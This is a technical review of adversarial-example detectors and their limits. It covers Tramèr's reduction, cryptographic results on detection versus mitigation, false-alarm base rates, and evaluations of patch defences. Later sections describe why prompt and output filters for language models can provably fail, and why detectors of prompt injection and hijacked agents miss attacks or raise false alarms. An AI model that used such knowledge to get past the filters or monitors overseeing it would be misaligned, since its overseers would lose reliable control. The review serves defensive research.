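Nobody knows how to turn extra computation into much more robustness, and the evidence suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for an artificial task, robust classification needs more data than standard classification, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new ones. The constructed classifier also can't use its unlimited computation for training, where it might help more. Many detectors are simple statistical tests on a network's features,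 and it would be surprising if such a test contained a breakthrough that years of work on classifiers missed.

Later work partly tests the claim about computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, three points above the previous record, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations in training. They estimate from the trend that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

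So more computation does improve robustness, at least when it is also used to generate more synthetic data, but the amount needed is very large. This supports Tramèr's argument but doesn't prove it, because Bartoldson and colleagues used the computation for training, while the constructed classifier uses it for searching. Nobody can run that search to find out how much it would help.

They also found a limit that applies to any classifier. In a small study, people gave the original label to only about 90% of the images produced by an attack on the best model, because the other 10% no longer looked like their original class. By the theorem, a detector with well over 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier that recovers the original labels at 8/255 more often than people do.

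The proof therefore gives good reason to doubt a strong detection claim, but it does not refute the claim. For some artificial tasks, limits on computing power change the relation between detection and classification.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For each, he calculated the robust accuracy with detection implied by the reported results at the tested distance ε, and compared it with the robust accuracy of the best classifier he knew of at ε/2. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a classifier more robust than the best existing one.

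One of the 12 is the detector in *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2019). Its results on CIFAR-10 imply 75% robust accuracy with detection at an L2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, a classifier then exists with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45. The record at 1.45 was 30%.

Another is a detector by Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021). Their classifier mislabelled 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. At an L2 distance of 4, the detector missed at most 19% of adversarial examples and flagged at most 20% of clean images. In the worst case these errors all fall on different images, which leaves

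100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56%

The implied classifier would have 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best existing classifier had 10%. Unlike most of the others, Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but Tramèr concludes that those attacks were very probably too weak.

Their result on MNIST looks wrong even without the theorem. It allows the attacker to change an image by an L2 distance of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can usually replace a 3 with a genuine image of another digit, and a useful detector has to accept genuine images.

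The table shows 11 of Tramèr's 16 comparisons (he assessed two of the detectors on two datasets each). The records are the ones he used in 2022.

| Detector | Dataset | ε | Implied accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
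| *GAT* | CIFAR-10 | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

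Tramèr describes the 12 implied classifiers as far beyond the best then known. That is fair for nine of them, but the margin is 7 points for Feinman and colleagues, 4 for Grosse and colleagues, and only 2 for a detector not in the table. His sum of the errors is cautious, though, because he counts an image twice if it causes two kinds of error.

The word "claim" is also a little strong. Most of the designers reported detection rates against a fixed list of attacks, and Tramèr treats these rates as estimates of the worst case. Designers who never said their detector would stop every attack have not claimed a breakthrough. But a detector would need to stop nearly every attack to be a reliable defence, so the comparison is still appropriate.

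The test can expose results that are too good to be true, but a detector that passes it may still not be robust. Roth and colleagues' detector passed, with an implied robust accuracy of only 66%, well below the record of 79%, yet Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated it. Attackers had also broken several of the other detectors before 2022, so for those the theorem explains failures that were already known.

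### The records since 2022

Classifiers have improved since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with a standard set of four attacks. As of July 2026, these were the best results:

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
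| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 has risen about 9 points from the 66.6% that Palumbo and colleagues cite.

None of these budgets matches the distances in Tramèr's review, but a model's robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so some comparisons are still possible. In three cases, the implied classifier would still be a breakthrough. The results of Lee and colleagues imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the best listed model has only 75.28% at the smaller budget of 8/255. *GAT* implies 90% at an L2 distance of 0.85, compared with a record of 87.28% at 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, where no listed model can exceed 62.12%.

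The leaderboard has no figures near the L2 distances relevant to Miller and colleagues (1.45) and Raghuram and colleagues (2). Their margins over the 2022 records were 45 and 46 points, so progress of the size seen at 8/255 would be far too small to close them.

At least one comparison may no longer hold. Ma and Liu's 2019 detector implied an ImageNet classifier with 68% robust accuracy at 1/255, when the best classifier Tramèr used had 55%. Today's best model has 62.12% at 4/255 and might well reach 68% at 1/255. Tramèr's ImageNet classifiers dated from 2019, so this comparison was probably already out of date. The detector's CIFAR-10 results remain remarkable because they imply a classifier with 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, which is more than the clean accuracy of any of the 98 models on the L∞ leaderboard.

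### Certified detectors

All of these figures come from attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A certified method instead proves, for a given image, that no alteration within the budget can succeed, but its figures are much lower.

A common technique, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lower limit for the correct class at the last layer is above the upper limit for every other class, no permitted alteration can change the answer. The limits become looser with every layer, so the method often fails to certify images on which the network is in fact robust.

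A certified detector has an additional "abstain" class. Certifying it requires proving that, for every permitted alteration, either the correct class or the abstain class scores higher than every wrong class.

Tramèr compared a certified detector from 2021, by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, with a certified classifier from 2020. On CIFAR-10, the detector had a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255 and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, to 16/255 and 8/255, the figures were 32% and 33%. He takes this as evidence that a reject option doubles the distance a defence can cover and does little more. With only two pairs of numbers, the close match may be partly luck. He also notes that unlimited computation clearly helps with certification, since one could check every permitted alteration.

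Robust detection and robust classification have both since improved. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) used a tighter method of proof and gave the detector several abstain classes, since a single class would force it to put all adversarial examples in the same category, even if they have little in common. The certified accuracy was 42.4% at 8/255 and 37.2% at 16/255.

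The figure for 16/255 is too high by Tramèr's definition. The network labels only 33.75% of clean images correctly, so its accuracy by that definition can be at most 33.75%. Some of the certified images must be ones it rejects even when clean. The figures for the 2021 detector may be slightly too high for the same reason.

For classifiers, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists a best certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, up from 33%. SortNet, which has a specialised architecture, achieved that result. The paper's own method has the best result for a conventional network, at 35.84%.

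The converse construction is practical here because a certificate can replace the search. A system that accepts an image only if it can certify SortNet's answer within 8/255 is a detector with a certified accuracy of at least 40.39% at 16/255. That is better than the detector Baharlouei and colleagues designed for the purpose. At 8/255, their detector is only 2 points ahead of SortNet, and it labels 43% of clean images correctly compared with SortNet's 55%. So far, training a certified network to abstain has added little to what a good certified classifier already provides.

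### Cases outside the theorem

The theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patch attacks, which can change one small area of an image by any amount, have no such distance. For example, if one 5-by-5 patch changes the top left corner of an image and another changes the bottom right, a single patch that covers both changes would have to cover nearly the whole image.

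For patch attacks, the proof fails at the step that adds the two distances. The attacker pastes in one patch, and the classifier's search may try a patch somewhere else, so the result can differ from the clean image in two places. A detector built for single patches has no guarantee on such an image. The proof does work for a detector that withstands any two patches, and would then yield a classifier that withstands one. This argument does not show how well patch detectors work in practice.

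The theorem also assumes that the detector is fixed before the inputs arrive. Palumbo and colleagues drop this assumption and also train on the unlabelled test images, including any that an attacker has altered. With rejection added, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.9% at 8/255. The best result at 4/255 at the time was 79%. They call this the theoretical upper bound and are reassured that their result is below it, but a better classifier would raise it.

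Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), put no limit on how different the test inputs may be. Their method looks for classifiers that agree with all the training labels but disagree as much as possible with the original classifier on the test inputs, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. They prove limits on the errors among accepted inputs and the share of clean inputs rejected. The reduction does not apply to this setting, because there is no ε to halve. The guarantee has not yet led to a strong practical defence. When Palumbo and colleagues attacked a version of the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 14.5%, at a setting that rejected no images.

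## What changes when attacker and defender have limited computing power

Tramèr's theorem turns a detector into a classifier that may need an infeasible amount of computation. Detection itself can also be infeasible. Even if adversarial inputs differ from clean ones in a way that no attacker can remove, a detector can fail because the difference takes too long to compute.

### A difference that nobody can compute

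Encryption is the standard example. In 1984, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a scheme that lets anyone encrypt a single bit, but only the owner of a secret key can read it. The owner picks two prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, 77, along with a helper number, 6. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random number r (not a multiple of 7 or 11), divides r² by 77 and sends the remainder. To encrypt a 1, the sender uses 6·r² in place of r². With r = 10, a 0 becomes 23 and a 1 becomes 61.

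The owner reads the bit by dividing by 7 and checking the remainder, which is always 1, 2 or 4 for an encrypted 0 and 3, 5 or 6 for an encrypted 1. Anyone can work out that 77 is 7 × 11, but if the primes have hundreds of digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find them, or read the bit without them, in a reasonable time.

The two kinds of number never overlap, yet a feasible program can hardly do better than guess which kind it has. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, define it with a guessing game. A sender tosses a coin to choose one of two distributions and draws x from it, and a program C guesses which distribution x came from. If

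Pr[C guesses correctly] = 1/2 + γ

then γ is the program's advantage. Two distributions are γ-indistinguishable for programs of size S if no program of that size has an advantage above γ. (Size counts elementary logical operations, so it roughly corresponds to running time.) A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has an advantage of (0.90 − 0.05)/2 = 0.425.

### Detection as a game

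*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) treats detection as a game between a defender and an attacker. The definitions below come from the October 2026 version of the paper, simplified to cover one input at a time.

Each task has a distribution of clean inputs and a rule h that gives every possible input its correct label. The attacker and defender both know what kind of task it is but can learn the details only from labelled examples. The defender trains a classifier f and publishes it with a rule R for flagging inputs. R may use a private string that the attacker never sees, such as random numbers. The attacker studies f and R and then produces an input x. There is no perturbation budget, so x doesn't have to resemble any particular clean input.

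An adversarial defence is a pair f and R such that f is accurate on clean inputs and, against every attacker up to a certain size, at least one of these conditions holds:

Robustness: Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)] < e

Distinguishability: |Pr[R flags x] − Pr[R flags a clean input]| ≥ g

In words, either f labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or R flags them at a different rate from clean inputs.

A transferable attack is a program that produces x without seeing any published model and beats every defender up to a certain size. Whatever label y and flag the defender's program gives, both of these must hold (with their own values of e and g):

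Transferability: Pr[y ≠ h(x)] ≥ e

Indistinguishability: |Pr[the defender flags x] − Pr[the defender flags a clean input]| < g

This is much stricter than ordinary transfer from one model to another, because the attack has to fool every classifier that a defender of that size could build, even one trained after x arrives.

The definition of a defence is quite lenient. It sets no limit on false positives, so R could flag half of all clean inputs and still qualify. R even counts as distinguishing the two kinds of input if it flags the attacker's inputs less often than clean ones.

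### One task with an attack and one with a defence

Gluch and Goldwasser use encryption to build a task with a transferable attack. Each input consists of a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the value of the encrypted bit. The two bits always match in clean inputs, so a classifier that reads only the visible bit is never wrong on them. Using the numbers above and 77 as the public key, (77, 0, 23) and (77, 1, 61) are clean inputs.

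The attacker chooses the two bits independently, so half the time they don't match. For example, the attacker might produce (77, 0, 61), whose correct label is 1 although its visible bit is 0. Without the secret key, a defender with limited computing power can't label the attacker's inputs noticeably better than by guessing, or flag them noticeably more often than clean ones.

In this task, adversarial inputs differ intrinsically from clean ones. The mismatch causes the classifier's error, so the attacker cannot remove it. A detector with unlimited computing power would catch every input that fools the classifier, but one with limited computing power cannot find the mismatch. By contrast, the image detectors described earlier mostly failed because attackers could remove the traces those detectors relied on.

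The same method can add a transferable attack to any task with two labels. Suppose every photograph in a collection of cats and dogs came with an encrypted 0, and the correct label switched whenever the encrypted bit was 1. An attacker could then replace the encrypted 0 with an encrypted random bit. The construction is very artificial, because the correct label depends on a bit that is always 0 in clean data. A person would see the same animal whether the bit was 0 or 1, so these inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

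At the other extreme, a defender can protect a threshold task even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Inputs are whole numbers, and the label is 1 for numbers at or above an unknown threshold. If the defender has seen 40 and 57 with label 0, and 61 and 80 with label 1, the threshold must be from 58 to 61. The defender flags 58, 59 and 60 and can label every other number with certainty. With 1,000 random examples, the flagged gap would typically cover about 0.2% of the range.

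Głuch and colleagues prove that such defences exist for every task whose possible labelling rules have a limited VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules that label a number 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule can label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

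They also show that transferable attacks exist only for tasks that are hard in a cryptographic sense. Any such attack provides two very different distributions that are easy to sample but that no feasible program can tell apart. Ordinary adversarial photographs probably don't count as transferable attacks in this sense if the defender can run a large enough program. People can still recognise what these photographs show, so a defender running a program that does what the brain does would label them correctly. Nobody knows how large that program would have to be.

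### Every classification task has an attack or a defence

In 2024, Głuch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has an adversarial defence, a transferable attack or a watermark, and possibly more than one of these. A watermark lets the owner of a classifier recognise stolen copies. The owner prepares secret questions that an independently trained classifier would answer correctly. Unless a thief has much more computing power, one who starts from the stolen classifier can't answer these questions correctly or tell them from ordinary inputs.

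The October 2026 version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper reduces the three options to two, because a watermark implies a transferable attack. Defenders who cannot answer the secret questions with the help of the owner's classifier cannot answer them without it either.

The new theorem covers tasks with two labels. It assumes that a program of size about √S can learn the task, ignoring constants and logarithms. Then either an attacker of size about S has a transferable attack against every defender of size about √S, or a defender of size about S has a defence against every attacker of size about √S. With S = 10¹², the winning side uses about a trillion operations and the other side about a million. (Strictly, the theorem covers a series of tasks with longer and longer inputs, and guarantees one of the two outcomes for about half of the lengths.)

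In the proof, the attacker and defender each pick a program. The defender earns points for labelling the attacker's input correctly and for flagging such inputs at a different rate from clean ones. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a best way of choosing programs at random, and these two strategies determine the defender's average score. If that score is low, the attacker's random mixture of programs is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defender can turn its own mixture into a defence.

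The mixture also explains the quadratic gap. A player can do well against every opposing program of size m by choosing among only about m·log m programs. Each of these has size m, so a single program containing all of them has size about m², again ignoring logarithms.

The table compares the guarantees of the two theorems, using Gluch and Goldwasser's calculations for a task the defender can learn with 1% error.

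| Guarantee | 2024 theorem | October 2026 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: every defender's error rate is at least | 10% | 10% |
| Attack: flag rates differ by less than | 80 points | 1 point |
| Defence: the attacker's inputs cause errors at a rate below | 44%, plus the chosen difference in flag rates | 25% |
| Defence: otherwise, flag rates differ by at least | the chosen difference | 0.005 points |

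Under the older theorem, a detector could flag 79% of the attacker's inputs and no clean ones, and the attack would still count as indistinguishable. The new theorem gives an attack whose inputs are much harder to tell from clean ones, but its defence is very weak. If R flags 5% of clean inputs and 5.005% of the attacker's, the defence meets the definition, but an operator would need about a hundred million inputs to notice the difference.

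The theorem does not show whether a practical task, such as labelling CIFAR-10 images, has an attack or a defence. Its proof shows that a good mixture of programs exists but gives no feasible way to find it, because there are far too many possible programs to search.

Głuch and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb. If the attacker can perform T operations, the defender should use about T², and if that fails, the task probably has a transferable attack. That conclusion seems too optimistic, since the defender may simply have used a poor method. The rule is also impractical. A defender facing an attacker with 10¹⁵ operations would need about 10³⁰, while Bartoldson and colleagues needed only a little over 10²¹ to train their best CIFAR-10 classifier.

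### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

The threshold defence works because the defender can identify the inputs whose labels the examples do not determine. *Beyond Perturbations* extends this idea to attackers who can submit any input. It is motivated by practical cases such as spammers, who often paste large coloured rectangles over explicit images to get them past a filter, instead of making invisible changes.

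No system can label arbitrary inputs correctly without the option to abstain, because an input may be unlike anything in the training data. The defender also has to see the unlabelled inputs as a batch before deciding which to reject. Otherwise, an attacker who finds a single error can send the same input repeatedly, since each copy looks normal on its own and only the cluster is suspicious. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with the first guarantees of this kind for all classes of limited VC dimension.

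Their method rejects inputs on which the classifier disagrees with a rival that fits all the training examples. It repeats this until no rival disagrees with the classifier on more than a small share of the remaining inputs. The correct labelling rule is one of the possible rivals, so when the method stops, the classifier is wrong on at most a small share of the accepted inputs.

With n training examples, n new inputs and VC dimension d, the share of new inputs that the system accepts and mislabels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

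√( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

The same limit applies to the share of clean inputs it rejects. Both limits hold for any inputs the attacker chooses and any amount of computing power. For d = 1 and δ = 1%, the limit is 5.4% with 10,000 examples and 0.65% with a million. Modern neural networks usually have a VC dimension larger than the number of training images, which pushes the limit above 100% and makes it useless. This may help explain why the method did poorly on CIFAR-10 when Palumbo and colleagues attacked it.

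### Flagging an input or correcting the answer

The defender in the game must commit to a classifier before the attacker moves. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Gluch and Goldwasser compared this with a defender who can compute a new answer after seeing the input. They call the first approach detection and the second mitigation, although a mitigating defender can also flag inputs.

A classification task allows detection if and only if it allows mitigation. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender returns the classifier's output f(x) along with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs the mitigator and flags the input if the mitigator flags it or if its answer differs from f(x). Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigator is right and f disagrees, f must be wrong. Both conversions are fast and need no perturbation budget,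 though the second makes the error rates several times larger.

The second conversion fails for generative tasks because two different answers may both be right. A model that writes summaries, for example, can produce many good ones for the same text. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task and prove that a defender can protect it by mitigation but not by detection.

In this task, every input has a level of difficulty. A valid answer to an input of level k is itself an input of level at least k + √k, rounded down. Starting from level 100, repeated answers reach at least levels 110, 120, 130 and 141. An attacker can feed the model its own answers until the input reaches a level the model cannot handle. Encryption hides the input's level, so no feasible detector can tell that the input is unusually hard.

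Reaching higher levels takes more training examples. After the attacker sends the input, a mitigating defender collects some fresh examples, enough to answer any input the attacker could have produced. If training took a million examples, the defender would need on the order of a thousand more.

The October 2026 version presents this as a result about the value of computation done after the input arrives. It adds a second task, in which the levels are steps in one long computation and the defender continues from the step that the attacker's input has reached. If training took S steps, the defender needs only about √S more to succeed, whereas a defender who fixes the model in advance always loses. This task also has no transferable attack against defenders with √S steps, so the rule that every task has an attack or a defence does not extend to generation. It is still unknown whether classification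 needs the quadratic gap.

### What the constructions assume

Unlike the theorem about classification, the constructed tasks need cryptography, and the generative tasks combine several tools. The table describes these tools in plain words.

| Tool | What it has to do | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Nobody can feasibly tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 without the secret key | Classification task with an attack |
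| Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption | Anyone can compute on encrypted data without reading it, and any name can serve as a public key | Both generative tasks |
| Strongly unforgeable signatures | Only the owner of the signing key can produce new valid signatures | Generative task based on examples |
| Zero-knowledge succinct arguments | A short proof shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it | Generative task based on examples |
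| Incrementally verifiable computation | A short proof shows that a long computation is correct so far, and anyone can extend it step by step | Generative task based on steps |
| Non-parallelising problems | Some computations take many steps in a row, however many machines share the work | Generative task based on steps |

Ordinary public-key encryption is widely used, but some of the other assumptions are stronger. For example, Gluch and Goldwasser assume that the amount of computation needed for each operation on encrypted data doesn't grow with the length of the whole computation. This is known to be possible only under a further assumption.

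The generative tasks are also very different from what people ask models to do. In the task based on examples, a correct answer is a proof that one knows more signatures than the question required. The results show that mitigation can succeed where detection fails, but they are not evidence that this happens when a model writes summaries or code.

### Filters for language models

A prompt filter is a detector that checks requests to a language model and blocks those likely to lead to harmful output. It usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

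A filter as powerful as the model might avoid the problem, but Ball and colleagues point out that its owner would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment.

This conclusion goes further than the proof. Ball and colleagues built the model specifically for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. Their argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from a prompt filter that has to work for every possible model, but it doesn't show how many harmful prompts a filter would miss when protecting an ordinary one.

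Checking the model's output instead gives the filter more information. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For the proof, they construct both the model and a standard of harm that no feasible filter can apply. They agree that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise in the text itself.

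## False alarms and the use of a detector as one layer of defence

A detector can be worth running even if a determined attacker could evade it. Its value depends on how much harder it makes an attack and how many clean inputs it rejects.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 95 of the attacks. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean images, and these are false alarms. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, and a person who spent a minute on each alert would need about 168 hours to find the 95 attacks.

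When Carlini and Wagner re-tested the inner-layer detector of Metzen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%. If 100 out of a million images were attacks, a detector with those rates would flag 81 attacks and 279,972 clean images, so only about one alert in 3,500 would be real.

The share of alerts that are real is the precision. If π is the base rate, meaning the share of all inputs that are attacks, then

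precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When attacks are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the last few points of the true positive rate. Raising the first detector's true positive rate from 95% to 100% would add five correct alerts. For half of its alerts to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

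The area under the ROC curve doesn't show any of this, because it does not depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack, but 8.3% if one in 1,000 is.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports measurements of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has tricked into doing something else. One detector had an area under the curve of 87.9%, yet when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every real one. Its precision was 11.7% if the other 98% of runs were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult cases.

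The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on how much disruption each one causes. Calling a customer back before a large bank transfer is a minor inconvenience compared with the possible loss, but blocking routine calls would soon drive customers away. An operator can also raise precision without changing the detector by checking only the most valuable transactions, where attacks are probably more common.

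### Combining several tests

If a system rejects an input whenever any one of its detectors does, the false alarms add up. Ten independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% of clean inputs. The total is lower if the detectors tend to flag the same clean inputs, but it can't fall below 1%. To keep the total at 1% with independent errors, the defender would have to lower each detector's false positive rate to about 0.1%, and each would then catch fewer attacks.

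Li and Li's chain of classifiers is the extreme case. Carlini and Wagner report that its false positive rate was 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. The first stage alone flagged 37% of clean images on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10. If every stage did the same and the errors were independent, five or six stages would produce the 92% rate, and seven or eight would produce the 98% rate.

Those totals follow from the rule Carlini and Wagner describe, under which the chain accepts an image only if every stage accepts it. If the chain instead rejected an image only when every stage rejected it, it would flag no more clean images than its first stage does, but it would also catch no more attacks. Its true positive rate would be at most 62% on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, so the chain would be of little use under either rule.

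The table shows the same choice for two detectors, each with the 95% and 1% rates from the first example, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks flagged, of 100 | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Reject if either flags | 99.75 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Reject only if both flag | 90.25 | 100 | 47% |

Requiring both detectors to flag an input looks far better, but the improvement relies heavily on their false alarms being independent. An unusual photograph may well confuse both detectors. If the second detector also flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms, there would be about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100, and the precision would be about 4%.

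Combining detectors with learned weights can also produce more false alarms than using one of them alone. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested such a combination on a related task, detecting AI-generated images. The combination's false positive rate was 9.4 times that of one of its members. If 1% of images were AI-generated, precision would be 13% for the combination and 57% for that member.

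### What a report on a detector should contain

A published detection rate means little without the matching false positive rate. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) re-examined Attacks Meet Interpretability, a 2018 detector that protects a face-recognition network. The detector strengthens the neurons linked to features people recognise, such as eyes and noses, and weakens the others. It flags the image if the network's answer changes.

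The original test set contained only adversarial examples, so the results gave no indication of how often the detector would reject an ordinary photograph.

The results also depended on a setting called β, which controls how much the detector strengthens neurons. With the default value of 60, Ma and Ye detected 19% of the images from one attack, compared with the 97% reported in the original paper. They got exactly 97% by changing β to 8. They needed values from 8 to 19 to match the published figures for five other attacks. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so they can't choose β to suit it.

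Ma and Ye then tried β = 5 on images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The detector caught all 1,320 images that fooled the network, but it also flagged 92% of those the network had labelled correctly (4,948 of 5,385). With the default setting, it had caught 10 of the 13 images that fooled the network and flagged only 10 of the 4,251 labelled correctly. The correctly labelled images were failed attacks, so 92% is only a rough guide to the false positive rate on clean photographs, but a detector with a rate that high would be useless even if it caught every attack.

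The detector's results also varied between computers. It caught one altered face on Windows and on a Mac but missed it on Linux, where Ma and Ye also used different software to run the network. They compared only a handful of images this way.

Carlini and Wagner pointed out in 2017 that an accuracy of 60% can describe a very useful detector or a useless one. On a test set that is half adversarial, a detector scores 60% if it catches a fifth of the attacks with no false alarms, and also if it catches every attack but flags four-fifths of the clean images. They recommended reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. They also asked designers to release their code, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done, even on request.

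A false positive rate of 1% is convenient for comparing detectors but often far too high for practical use. Measuring lower rates requires many clean inputs. A detector that raised no false alarms on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could still have a true rate of 0.03%, or 300 false alarms per million clean inputs.

The choice of clean inputs can matter as much as their number. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the true positive rate, but it also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related topics taken from public collections. Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style, but many remained on the public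 prompts. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts to be difficult, so the false alarm rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower.

An operator also has to fix the threshold before seeing the traffic. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets each detector's threshold on the same harmless inputs used to evaluate it, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Updates to the model can then make a threshold out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that, for detectors that read a language model's activations, ordinary updates to the model changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold but hardly changed the area under the ROC curve. Re-estimating the false positive rate on trusted harmless prompts after each update revealed most of the damaging changes.

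### Attackers who don't know or can't retry

Many detectors work well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. On CIFAR-10, for example, the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues caught 95% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack. Such detectors are useful against people who run published attack software unmodified.

A high detection rate is much less useful if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to any defence that stops 95% of attacks, since an attacker can test many variants on a private account before using one in public. If the service closed the account after the first rejected image and new accounts were hard to get, the attacker would usually fail.

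This is why the operator's response to an alert matters. It also matters whether the attacker can practise on a copy of the detector or something close to it.

### Adversarial patches

Some attacks leave a trace because of the setting they are designed for. An adversarial patch, for example, is a pattern that someone can print and wear or stick on an object. It covers only a small area, but the attacker can change the pixels there by any amount. The patch is therefore usually visible, and a defence can try to find it and blank it out.

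Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 such defences on models that locate people in images, using 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 images. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model finds people when a patch is meant to hide them. The last column describes what happened when the attacker designed the patch with knowledge of the defence.

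| Defence | Mean score | Lowest score | Against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | – |
| SAC | 61 | 21 | Easily bypassed |
| PAD | 76 | 41 | Largely unaffected |
| NutNet | 77 | 56 | More vulnerable than PAD |
| Jedi | 59 | 19 | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | 57 | 6 | Relatively robust |

SAC trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, using a large general-purpose model that divides an image into objects. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's robustness to the difficulty of following gradients through that model. This is a weak reason for confidence, because the difficulty may be only gradient masking.

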